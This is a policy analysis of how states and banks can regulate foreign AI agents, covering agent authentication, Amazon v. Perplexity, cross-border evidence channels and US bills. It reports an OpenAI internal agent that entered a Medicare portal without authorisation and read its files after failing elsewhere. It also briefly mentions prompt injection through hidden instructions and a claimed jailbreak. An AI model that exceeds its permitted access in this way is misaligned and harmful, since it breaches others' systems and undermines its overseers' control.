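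The token can also limit what the agent does. A customer might allow it to read the balance and to pay up to 100 a month to people on a saved list. For payments to anyone else, the bank asks the customer to confirm by phone. European banks already ask for confirmation of most online payments, with a code that works for only one amount and one payee. Agents need such limits more than budgeting apps do, because an agent reads web pages and messages as it works and may follow instructions that a criminal has hidden in them. The cap would limit the criminal to 100 a month.

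The bank logs each request with the key, the token and the result. This log is in country B, where the regulator can demand it. By contrast, the company in Milan that used a Texan agent to sort job applications might have needed a special contract to see the agent's logs. The bank's log records what the agent did in the account, but the user's instructions to the agent stay on the provider's server.

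Finally, the bank refuses agents without a valid signature. This is easy on a connection built for agents, but much harder on a website built for people, where an agent can click through the login page. The bank has to guess from clues such as a data-centre address or oddly regular clicks. Suppose a bank gets 1,000,000 logins a day, 20,000 of them by unidentified agents. Its detector catches 90% of those agents and wrongly flags 1% of the human customers.

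- Agents flagged: 20,000 × 0.9 = 18,000
- People flagged: 980,000 × 0.01 = 9,800

People account for 35% of the flagged logins. If three-quarters of the agents move to the signed connection, the detector flags only 4,500 agents but still 9,800 people, and the share of people rises to 69%. As more agents identify themselves, it makes less sense to lock out everyone the detector flags, and the bank would do better to ask them for a fresh confirmation.

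### The standards and their backers

Technology and payment companies have written standards for most of these steps. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is responsible for the general ones. The payment standards in the table date from 2025.

| Standard | What it covers | Main backers |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Signatures on an agent's web requests | An IETF working group; engineers at Cloudflare and Google wrote the early drafts |
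| OAuth | The user's permission and its limits | IETF; most large online services use it |
| Agent Payments Protocol | A signed record of what the user agreed to buy | Google, with Mastercard, PayPal and others |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Checkout through an assistant, with the shop remaining the seller | OpenAI and Stripe |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Proof to a shop that an approved agent is calling | Visa, with Cloudflare |

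OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025. Shopify, which runs online shops for other companies, has opened its checkout to agents (Wu, 2026, *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*). American companies lead most of this work and adoption is voluntary, but country B can write a recognised standard into its law instead of inventing one.

Suppose signing costs the provider 0.02 million and obeying the under-16 rule costs 0.3 million. In the earlier model, where the provider earns 1 million a year from country B, it should sign if refusal by the banks would cost it more than 2% of those earnings, even if it expects never to be fined. But if the register also removes companies that break the under-16 rule, access to the banks costs 0.32 million. A companion that few people use for banking would then stay off the register, so linking the two rules gives country B more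 power over a general-purpose assistant than over a companion.

### Agents that use the customer's own login

A user can avoid all these checks by handing the agent a password or letting it work inside the user's own browser.

| How the agent enters | What the bank sees | What the bank can do |
|---|---|---|
| With a signature and a token | The provider, the customer and the agreed limits | Apply the limits, or refuse |
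| From the provider's server, with the customer's password | A correct password from a data-centre address | Ask the customer to confirm, or refuse such addresses |
| In the customer's browser | The customer's usual device and address | Look for odd behaviour, and confirm risky payments |

Banks can deal with shared passwords by moving customers to passkeys, logins that stay on the customer's device and open with a fingerprint or PIN. Passkeys don't help when a customer logs in and then lets an agent take over the browser, or when the agent runs entirely on the customer's own computer. An agent that runs this way may not have a provider to name.

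Some providers think agents should work this way. In a November 2025 post that SNEOS (2025) reproduces, Perplexity argued that "Your AI assistant must be indistinguishable from you", with the user's credentials, permissions and rights. Country B's bank rule would forbid that. Amazon also objects and has spent a year in court over the issue.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, after technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter failed to keep the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser out of Amazon's shop. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an agent. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User,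 Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that her order followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a platform can shut out a third party even if users have shared their logins with it.

The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August, largely because of how Comet works. The browser on the user's computer fetches Amazon's pages. The assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on how to navigate the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the judges concluded that the user enters Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the hacking statute could make it a crime for shoppers to help the assistant get access. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as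 MediaPost reported.

The ruling is narrow. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that Perplexity could still be liable in contract or tort. A footnote in the ruling preserves Amazon's right to control access through its terms of service. In comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Eric Goldman, an internet law professor who runs the blog that published it, asks what claims Amazon could then bring against its own customers. The judges also left open whether a provider with more control over its agent might itself count as entering the site.

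That open question covers the companion in country A, which runs on a rented server and contacts the bank from there. Wu thinks the software's location is a poor test, since providers are moving agents onto their own machines. Wu would instead ask whose errand the agent is running. Under this test, a provider would share its user's right to enter unless it used the visit for its own purposes. This seems a sensible limit on a criminal hacking law. But the companion that hides its identity to pay for the ticket would still be running its user's errand, so country B can't rely on a hacking law to make agents identify themselves and needs to impose a separate duty.

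Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026), and the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the accusation concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon and proves true, it would weaken the factual basis of the August ruling.

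Amazon had meanwhile started to block another agent, Meta's newly launched assistant Muse. Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse, and on 20 September users began to see a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's terms. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords or payment details. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

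Amazon didn't need a court's permission to block Muse, and a bank in country B wouldn't need it either. But Amazon's earlier attempts to block Comet failed, even though Amazon has far more engineers than a ticket shop does.

### JPMorgan and account access

American banks have also begun to set their own terms. Citi and Bank of America restrict outside agents in customers' accounts. In 2025 JPMorgan, the largest American bank, had a similar dispute with data aggregators, the companies that fetch account data for budgeting and payment apps. The bank complained that most of their requests came when no customer was using the app, and demanded fees for access that had been free. By November, the aggregators behind more than 95% of the requests had agreed to pay, CNBC reported.

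A bank that can charge an aggregator can probably charge an AI agent's provider too. Country B's rule should therefore settle whether banks may charge for the identified access that it requires. If banks can set any price, a small foreign provider might meet all the regulator's requirements and still be unable to afford access.

### The Medicare portal

A bank at least knows that someone has logged in, but the Australian government learned only from OpenAI's email that one of the company's agents had got into a Medicare website.

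The site was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026 the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent then entered the Medicare portal without authorisation and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or credentials, or had deleted anything.

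| Date | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security staff record the incident, after a review of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator hear of it | 92 |

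OpenAI took most of that time, including four weeks between recording the incident and reporting it. The government also took nine days to pass the news from one agency to the Prime Minister's office. The dates come from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages, which the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, released on 23 November at a senator's request. The documents also show that government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

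White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that in October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to members of a parliamentary committee on AI and described new internal safeguards. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese published 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident. The government accepted all of them but kept the review's findings secret, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. He called the incident "completely unacceptable" and its direct effects minor.

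Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the government's plans:

- A new AI safety regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach security and safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents "rapidly".
- The AI Safety Institute, a government body, would carry out the independent checks.
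- Ministers would consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance".
- They would also consider a "failure to prevent" offence, for a company that develops an AI model and does not take reasonable steps to stop it doing harm.

The third recommendation is only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Ministers expect to legislate in 2027.

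The "failure to prevent" offence would avoid the problem that defeated Amazon. Hacking laws generally apply only if a person knew that the access was unauthorised, and OpenAI says that the breach was unintentional. Albanese did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Under the new offence, prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company meant the agent to enter. Australia has had a similar offence since 2024 for companies whose staff or agents bribe foreign officials. As described, however, the AI offence applies to the company that develops the model, so it might not cover the companion's provider, which rents its model from another company.

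#### An absent provider

OpenAI had good reasons to cooperate with Australia. In 2025 it had announced a Sydney office and an agreement on a large data centre there. By late September the breach had increased scrutiny of data-centre approvals, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

If the agent's provider had been a small company in country A that never sent an email, Australia might not have learned of the breach. A reporting duty puts little pressure on a company that the state can't punish for keeping quiet. Services Australia would have had to find the intrusion itself. Auditors had earlier judged its arrangements for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*.

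Even if the agency's staff had found traces of the visit, they might have seen only an address in a rented data centre. Getting the customer's name or making an arrest would normally require help from the country where the data centre is. A fine would run into the same problems that Ofcom has had with 4chan. A network block would not have stopped the agent from reaching the portal.

Australia would still have had full control over its own computers. Services Australia could have fixed the flaw, moved non-public files off a public-facing server, and watched its logs for unusual requests. The government is now pushing its agencies to strengthen their security. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* warns them that advanced AI creates a "vulnerability storm" for bodies with old systems and weak security. These measures work against intruders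 from any country, but Australian taxpayers pay for them, not the provider.

Agent authentication would probably not have kept this agent out, because an agent that gets in through a flaw doesn't need a token, but it might have shortened the delay. OpenAI discovered the breach in a review of billions of past runs. If OpenAI had signed all its agents' requests, Services Australia could have found OpenAI's key in the portal's logs as soon as it noticed something odd. A provider that wants to hide would not sign, so signatures help mainly with accidents at companies willing to admit them.

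### Objections to the checks

Critics worry that these checks entrench large companies. Wu points out that Amazon objects to other companies' agents in its shop while its own "Buy for Me" feature buys from other retailers' sites. If every service can refuse any agent, the biggest services can reserve their customers for their own assistants. A private list of trusted agents creates a similar risk, since a small developer who can't get onto it loses access to much of the web. Amazon answers that a business may choose which go-betweens it works with, as restaurants do with delivery apps.

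That answer is reasonable for a restaurant, but much less so for a tax office or a bank that people can't easily leave. The EU's payments directive is a better model for those services because it gives approved companies a right to enter with the customer's consent. Country B could let its banks refuse an agent only for published reasons, such as a missing signature or signs of fraud. A public register would also keep the list of trusted agents out of private hands, although a court would then need to review the government's refusals.

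These checks could also harm lawful assistants. A user may not want a shop to know which assistant is calling, since the shop could then refuse service or raise its prices. Perplexity argues that companies have no right to discriminate between users in this way. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the Ninth Circuit to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws.

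This objection is strong for pages that anyone can read, where an unidentified agent can do little harm beyond extra traffic. It is weaker for a bank account, where the customer is already identified and a mistake can cost them the month's rent. Country B can limit its rule to agents that log in or spend money, and exempt an assistant that only compares ticket prices.

The burden on disabled people is harder to remove by careful drafting. A blind customer might rely on an agent to fill in a form that a screen reader can't handle, and someone who can't use a mouse might have software click for them. A bank's detector can flag both as unidentified agents, so disabled customers are probably over-represented among the 9,800 people the example detector flags each day. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, has warned since 2005 that puzzles meant to stop bots also stop people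 with disabilities.

Signed agents could help here, because a blind customer with an approved agent would no longer have to navigate like a sighted person using a mouse. That works only if the customer's preferred tool has a provider that signs, and many accessibility tools are small free projects that may not have one. Banks would still need another way to confirm a customer's identity, such as a phone line with trained staff. In the EU, the European Accessibility Act has required consumer banking services and online shops to be accessible since June 2025. Country B could write a similar duty into the bank rule and make banks publish how many customers they wrongly lock out.

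## Help and obstruction from the host state

A bank in country B can turn the companion away, but nobody in country B can make the companion's provider hand over logs, add an age check or switch off a server. Country A can do all of this with its ordinary powers because the provider and its servers are in country A. It can use those powers to help country B, or it can protect the provider. It can also, for its own reasons, bar foreigners from using a product, as the United States did in June 2026.

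### The June 2026 order

Anthropic received a letter from the US government at 5.21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, ordering it to block all foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners that Tuesday. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the letter as an export control directive that covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own staff. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers worldwide that night.

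The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, or "jailbreak" it. A well-known figure had claimed on X two days earlier to have done so. Anthropic replied that the technique it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

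Anthropic named no statute as the basis for the order. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that it came from the Commerce Department, which runs most American export controls. Two features of those controls help to explain the order. The department can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence to export a particular product, as it did with Nvidia's chips in 2022. And under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order was still a large step, because it was the first export control on specific AI models and the department's earlier guidance had generally not treated using software on a remote server as exporting it.

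#### Why everyone lost access

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the shutdown to the difficulty of applying a nationality rule to a cloud service that many customers share.

A geoblock would not have been enough, because it estimates where people are, and the order concerned what passport they hold. Suppose a model has 10 million users, 6 million of them at home and 4 million abroad. Among those at home, 7% are foreign nationals, and among those abroad, 3% are citizens. Even a perfect geoblock makes two kinds of mistake:

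- Foreigners at home who keep access: 6,000,000 × 0.07 = 420,000
- Citizens abroad who lose it for no reason: 4,000,000 × 0.03 = 120,000

To do better, the provider would need proof of citizenship from each user, and most American driving licences don't show it. Business customers are harder still to check, because a company may use one account for thousands of employees whom the provider never sees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises both AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality.

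Anthropic might have built such checks with a few months' notice, since it already demands identity documents from some suspicious accounts, but it had only an evening. It called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access. By November the public could again use a Fable model, the newer Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced that month in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2".

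Country B's under-16 rule raises a similar difficulty, because an internet connection doesn't reveal a user's age or nationality. If a regulator demands immediate compliance, a provider that takes the order seriously may therefore shut down its service for everyone.

The order took effect much faster than Ofcom's enforcement has. Within hours of one letter, a company withdrew products worldwide that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, even though it disagreed with the order. In the earlier model, a provider can't treat *p* as small when the order comes from its own government. The order could also have stopped agents whose providers never received a letter. If the companion had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped working that night, wherever its provider was. The order gave foreign customers a new reason to look for models made in their own countries.

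#### China's plan

PYMNTS's *China Weighs Blocking Foreign Access to Top AI Models* (2026) summarises a Reuters report of 7 July, based on unnamed sources, that China's Ministry of Commerce had met companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. The limits could cover both models that companies keep on their own servers and models that anyone can download. Officials also raised the idea of making the theft or leaking of AI technology an offence under national security law.

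No general ban seems to have followed by the autumn. The Chinese company Moonshot published the trained parameters of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 4 November, and "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (Raschka, December 2026) ranks it first among downloadable models. Alibaba did not publish the parameters of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max ("Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals", Bloomberg, November 2026), but that may be a commercial choice, since many companies prefer to charge for access to their best model.

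### Getting evidence from the host state

Cutting off supply serves the host state's own aims. A regulating state more often wants something smaller, such as the logs that show what an agent did. The traditional way to get them is mutual legal assistance, in which one state gathers evidence for another's criminal case under a treaty. If country B's police wanted the companion's logs, the request would go through these steps:

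1. The police send it to country B's central authority, usually an office in the justice ministry, which forwards it to its counterpart in country A.
2. Officials in country A check it against the treaty and their own law, and often send it back for more detail.
3. A local prosecutor takes it to a judge. In the United States, the judge needs "probable cause" before ordering a company to hand over the content of messages, and many foreign requests at first fail to show it.
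4. The provider hands over the data, and officials review it before sending it on.

In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that American authorities took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for evidence. The EU AI Act requires many businesses to keep an agent's logs for six months, so the logs may be deleted before an answer arrives. The police can reduce this risk by asking the host state early to have the data preserved.

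More basically, the treaties mainly cover crime. Ofcom was investigating breaches that lead to regulatory fines, so the treaty that 4chan's lawyers accused it of bypassing would probably not have helped it much. Country B could make breaches of its under-16 rule a crime, but country A may refuse to search a company's records over conduct its own law allows.

#### Direct orders under the CLOUD Act

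The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, allows a much faster route. It lets the United States sign agreements under which each side's investigators send orders for data straight to the other side's companies, without the other government reviewing each one. Britain has had such an agreement since October 2022 and Australia since January 2024. The US Justice Department told Congress that in the first two years British authorities had sent more than 20,000 orders to American companies, while American authorities had sent 63 to British companies.

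The agreements cover only serious crimes, which the British one defines as offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. British investigators may not target people in the United States, and the Act forbids using orders to infringe free speech. These terms could cover a case in which an agent helped to empty bank accounts, but not one about a missing age check. Investigators also need to know which company to ask, so Australia's agreement would have been little use in the Medicare portal case until OpenAI came forward.

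The UN Convention against Cybercrime would extend cooperation to many more states. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and more than 70 states signed it after it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, though the United States did not sign there. It takes effect after 40 ratifications. Members must outlaw hacking and several other computer crimes, and must help one another collect electronic evidence of any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups object that an authoritarian government can set a four-year sentence for criticising the president and then request a critic's messages. The treaty lets states refuse requests that they believe aim to punish someone's political opinions, but this safeguard works only if officials recognise such requests and are willing to refuse them.

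### Regulators acting for one another

Consumer and privacy regulators have their own channels, which don't require a crime and so fit an access rule better. Under the US SAFE WEB Act of 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can share confidential files with a foreign agency and use its legal powers to collect evidence for it. The foreign case must concern practices similar to those the FTC polices, such as fraud and deception, but the conduct need not break American law. By 2019 the FTC had issued more than 115 demands for information on behalf of foreign agencies. The Act expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it, as it has twice before.

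The Act also confirmed that the FTC can take action against an American company whose deceptive conduct in the United States harms people abroad. If the companion's provider were American and advertised age checks that did not exist, country B's regulator could ask the FTC to investigate, and the FTC could order the provider to stop the deception. The FTC could not directly enforce country B's under-16 rule, so it would have a much weaker case against a provider that openly admitted serving 15-year-olds.

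Data-protection authorities cooperate in similar ways. They must do so within the EU, where one national regulator leads each cross-border case, but elsewhere they rely on voluntary networks and agreements. The EU–US Data Privacy Framework of 2023 goes further by letting the FTC punish American companies for deception if they break a public promise to follow European-style privacy principles. The host state therefore enforces a foreign standard, but only against companies that volunteer.

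#### Ashley Madison

Cooperation between the Canadian and Australian privacy commissioners changed the conduct of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, run by a Toronto company. The commissioners investigated together after hackers published details from about 36 million accounts in 2015. They reported in 2016 that the site had displayed a security award the company had made up, and had kept data on people who had paid to have their profiles deleted.

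The company signed an agreement with the Canadian commissioner that Canada's courts could enforce, and gave the Australian commissioner a formal undertaking. Among other things, it agreed to stop keeping former users' data indefinitely. In December 2016 it settled with the FTC and a group of American states for $1.6 million and accepted a new security programme with outside assessments. The FTC used its SAFE WEB powers to share information with the other two regulators.

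Australia's position in this case was close to country B's. Its regulator faced a foreign company, and the company's home regulator joined the case. But Australia had two advantages. Canadian privacy law already prohibited much of what the company had done, so Canada was enforcing its own rules. The company also badly needed to look trustworthy, because its dating site had just exposed its customers. The European regulators that pursued Clearview had neither advantage.

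| Channel | What country B can get | Under-16 rule | Bank rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | Evidence for a criminal case | Only if a breach is a crime, and often only if country A agrees | Useful for hacking or fraud |
| CLOUD Act agreement | Data directly from American companies | No | Only for serious crime |
| UN cybercrime convention, once in force | Evidence of serious offences | Unlikely | Useful for hacking or fraud |
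| SAFE WEB Act | An FTC investigation | If the provider misled users | If the provider misled users |
| Privacy regulators | A joint investigation | For misuse of children's data | Little |

#### How much help is worth

The earlier estimate put the chance of collecting a fine from a small foreign provider at about 0.023. Two of its factors were low, the 30% chance of finding the provider's assets abroad and the 10% chance that a foreign court would release them. If country A's authorities always told country B where the money was, and their courts stayed as unwilling as before, the figure would be:

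0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.077

The expected cost of a 5 million fine would then be 0.38 million, more than the 0.3 million cost of compliance. So even a host state that never enforces foreign fines could change the provider's decision by sharing bank information. If it also released the money, the chance would rise to 0.77, the same as for a provider that keeps its money in country B.

Host states have little reason to help unless they share the rule's aim. Country B would get the most help from country A if A already protected children from companion agents. The two could agree that each regulator would treat a breach of the other's rule as a breach of its own. A host state that regards the rule as censorship may obstruct enforcement.

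### The GRANITE and HOMEFRONT bills

Two bills in the US House of Representatives would obstruct foreign regulators. Both respond largely to Ofcom's pursuit of 4chan. Reports disagree on what the bills do, mostly because several bills share a name. In February 2026, six months before any federal version existed, Brussels Signal's *US mulls visa bans and stripping immunity from EU officials* (2026) referred to the "recently approved US GRANITE Act". Wyoming's legislature was then considering its own GRANITE bill, which one chamber passed that month.

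| | House GRANITE bill | HOMEFRONT bill | Wyoming GRANITE bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 27 August 2026, by Michael Rulli | 8 September 2026, by Warren Davidson | Early 2026, by Daniel Singh |
| Foreign regulator's immunity | Removed for these suits | Set aside for these suits | Beyond a state's power to remove |
| What a successful claimant gets | A declaration that the order is unenforceable | A declaration, an injunction, legal fees and $25,000 | At least $1 million |
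| Officials' help to foreign regulators | Not addressed | Banned | State officials barred |
| Progress | Introduced | Introduced | Passed the state House 46–12, then stalled in the Senate |

The best account of the federal texts is *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act* (Byrne, 2026), which quotes the operative clauses. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, helped to write the Wyoming bill and supports all three bills. The GRANITE bill would forbid American courts to enforce any foreign judgment, fine, order or demand made under a "foreign censorship law". It defines this as a law that would conflict with the First Amendment and that restricts expression, targets it by content, viewpoint or speaker, or forces disclosures that would discourage it. Anyone who receives such a demand, even by email, could sue the regulator for a declaration. Ofcom could no longer rely on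 immunity, the ground on which 4chan lost in September.

The HOMEFRONT bill goes further on damages and official cooperation. Byrne (2026), in *Rep. Warren Davidson Introduces the HOMEFRONT Act*, quotes a clause that allows $25,000 in damages "notwithstanding chapter 97", the part of the US code that contains foreign states' immunity. Other clauses would stop federal, state and local officials from helping to investigate an American under a foreign censorship law, and would block extradition. As drafted, the bill may not cover orders from Ofcom, its main target, because its definition of a foreign order ends with "issued by a foreign court" and Ofcom is not a court. Byrne suggests adding "or a foreign state".

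If Congress made that change, the damages could add up. Office of Rep. Warren Davidson (2026) says that Ofcom had sent 197 information notices to businesses with American addresses. If every recipient sued and won once, the bill would come to

197 × $25,000 = $4,925,000

which is about 5% of the £72 million that Byrne gives as Ofcom's annual online safety budget. The legal costs of defending 197 lawsuits would probably hurt more.

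Neither bill appears to have advanced past introduction. Supporters were still pressing for the GRANITE bill in mid-November, when the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published *The GRANITE Act* (Inserra, 2026). Both bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

#### The case for the bills, and the regulators' case

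Supporters of the bills say that a demand can silence people even if nobody could enforce it. Byrne takes the rarity of public refusals among the 197 notices as proof that the threats work. R Street, a free-market think tank, adds in *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* that platforms usually keep a single set of rules worldwide, so a European or British demand can change what Americans may read. It presents the bill as an extension of the SPEECH Act, which Congress passed unanimously. It prefers the House version to Wyoming's because the House version offers a declaration, which gives nobody a financial reason to sue. In this view, the bills take nothing from other countries, which could still regulate inside their own borders.

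Regulators reply that they are only protecting users in their own markets. Ofcom says the Online Safety Act requires services to protect only users in Britain, and it has accepted geoblocks that leave American users unaffected. The European Commission defends its platform rules as an exercise of the EU's right to regulate its own market. Elected legislatures passed both laws. Immunity also protects American agencies, as Ofcom argued in the 4chan case, and the United States applies its own laws to foreign businesses. It arrested the founders of a foreign payment firm over bets placed by Americans. Without immunity rules, a foreign court could have heard claims against the FTC or the Justice Department over such cases.

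The regulators have the stronger argument about single worldwide rules, at least for services that can block a country. Four of the providers that Ofcom fined blocked the UK, and Americans lost nothing. The supporters have a stronger argument about demands for information. When a foreign regulator tells an American company to disclose data on its users or face prosecution, the company can't satisfy the demand by blocking that country afterward, and the people affected may have no connection with the regulating state.

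#### What the bills would change

The shield would change little for a provider with nothing abroad, because American courts already refuse to collect foreign penalties. In the earlier model, a complete bar would reduce the expected cost of the fine from about 0.12 million to zero, but the provider was already better off ignoring it. The shield would affect companies that now obey because they don't know how weak the threat is.

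Large platforms would gain less than the debate suggests. Alexandersson (2026), a Swedish critic of online censorship, points out in *GRANITE ACT* that most of them have European subsidiaries, often in Ireland, which EU regulators could still fine. Byrne accepts that global companies would have to consider withdrawing their staff, data centres and bank accounts from regulating states to get the full benefit. If they did, those states would lose the local assets that make their fines effective.

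Byrne also expects search engines, payment firms and Cloudflare to use the House bill against orders to cut off an American site. That would matter to country B, which depends on such intermediaries. But a court in country B can enforce its own order to Apple's local company about a local store, and an American declaration would not protect the store's assets in country B.

If the GRANITE bill removed even the threat of fining websites wholly within the United States, British ministers would probably find network blocking more attractive. The security engineer Alec Muffett thinks the bill would leave Britain with only a national firewall to use against such sites, but that overstates the change, since Ofcom already can't collect fines from them.

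The bills would treat country B's two rules differently. A provider could argue that the under-16 rule restricts the companion's speech. American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it was, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death. Even protected speech can be subject to age limits. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check visitors' ages, and that ruling might place Ofcom's largest fine against 4chan outside both bills. The bank rule, which requires an agent to say who runs it before it moves money, has less to do with expression, and the banks enforce it anyway.

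### Visa bans and tariffs

The US executive branch has acted without waiting for Congress. In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would refuse visas to foreign officials it considered complicit in censoring Americans. In July it revoked the visa of Alexandre de Moraes, the Brazilian judge who had suspended X, and the Treasury then froze any assets he had in the United States. President Trump also imposed an extra 40% tariff on many Brazilian goods, citing Brazil's treatment of American platforms and its prosecution of Jair Bolsonaro. In December the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who championed the Digital Services Act, and the leaders of groups that campaign against online hate.

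The No Censors on our Shores Act could make such bans permanent policy by making foreign officials who censor Americans inadmissible and deportable. According to Byrne's *U.S. Web Censorship Shield Law Tracker* (2026), the bill reached the House calendar for a full vote on 9 April 2026, which puts it further along than either shield bill. Its sponsor, Darrell Issa, cites Brazil's suspension of X as the reason for the bill in his office's *Issa, GOP Colleagues Announce No Censors on Our Shores Act*.

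The effect on enforcement has been uneven. Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro in September 2025 despite the sanctions, and the US Treasury lifted those on Moraes in December. The European Commission fined X €120 million that month, after a year of tariff threats, and Ofcom fined 4chan three more times in March 2026. Fines might have been larger or quicker without the threats, but regulators rarely admit to that. Canada, however, dropped its tax on large digital companies in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. But a tax is easier to bargain away than a child-safety rule, and few countries depend on American trade as much as Canada does.

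The FTC cooperates with foreign agencies under the SAFE WEB Act, but it has also resisted some foreign demands. In August 2025 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned more than a dozen technology companies that they might break American law if they weakened Americans' privacy or censored them to satisfy foreign governments. A provider could therefore face a penalty at home if it obeyed country B by changing its service for Americans as well. This risk adds to *C*, the cost of compliance in the earlier model, only in that case.

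Britain faced the same objection over an order to Apple. In January 2025 it secretly ordered the company to provide a way into encrypted backups, reportedly covering users worldwide. American officials protested, and the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said her lawyers were examining whether the demand breached the CLOUD Act agreement. In August she announced that Britain had dropped the demand. According to the Financial Times, Britain issued a new order within weeks, limited to British users.

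## Agents built on downloadable models

The American order of June 2026 took effect within hours because one company controlled every copy of Fable 5. The next day a Chinese company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2. According to Lawfare, Z.ai marketed it as a model any business could download and run on its own hardware. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the trained parameters, or weights. With such a model and some free software, the 15-year-old in country B can have a companion with no provider in country A or anywhere else.

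### Building an agent at home

1. The user downloads the weights from a model-hosting site such as Hugging Face.
2. A free program loads the model and answers requests on the same computer, much as a company's server would. Tencent, the Chinese technology group, gives instructions for its Hy3 model that take a few lines of typed commands.
3. The user installs a free agent program and points it at the model. Tencent (2026) names OpenClaw, Cline and OpenCode among the tools for which it is making Hy3 available. The program passes the user's request to the model and carries out the clicks or commands that come back.
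4. For a companion, the user adds a description of its character and a file in which the program keeps notes on past conversations.

Users can run a downloaded model on their own computer or on one rented by the hour. Many find it easier to keep the agent program on their own computer and pay a company to run the open model. That company is a provider with customers and a bank account, so the enforcement mechanisms described earlier apply to it.

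### How good the models are, and what they need

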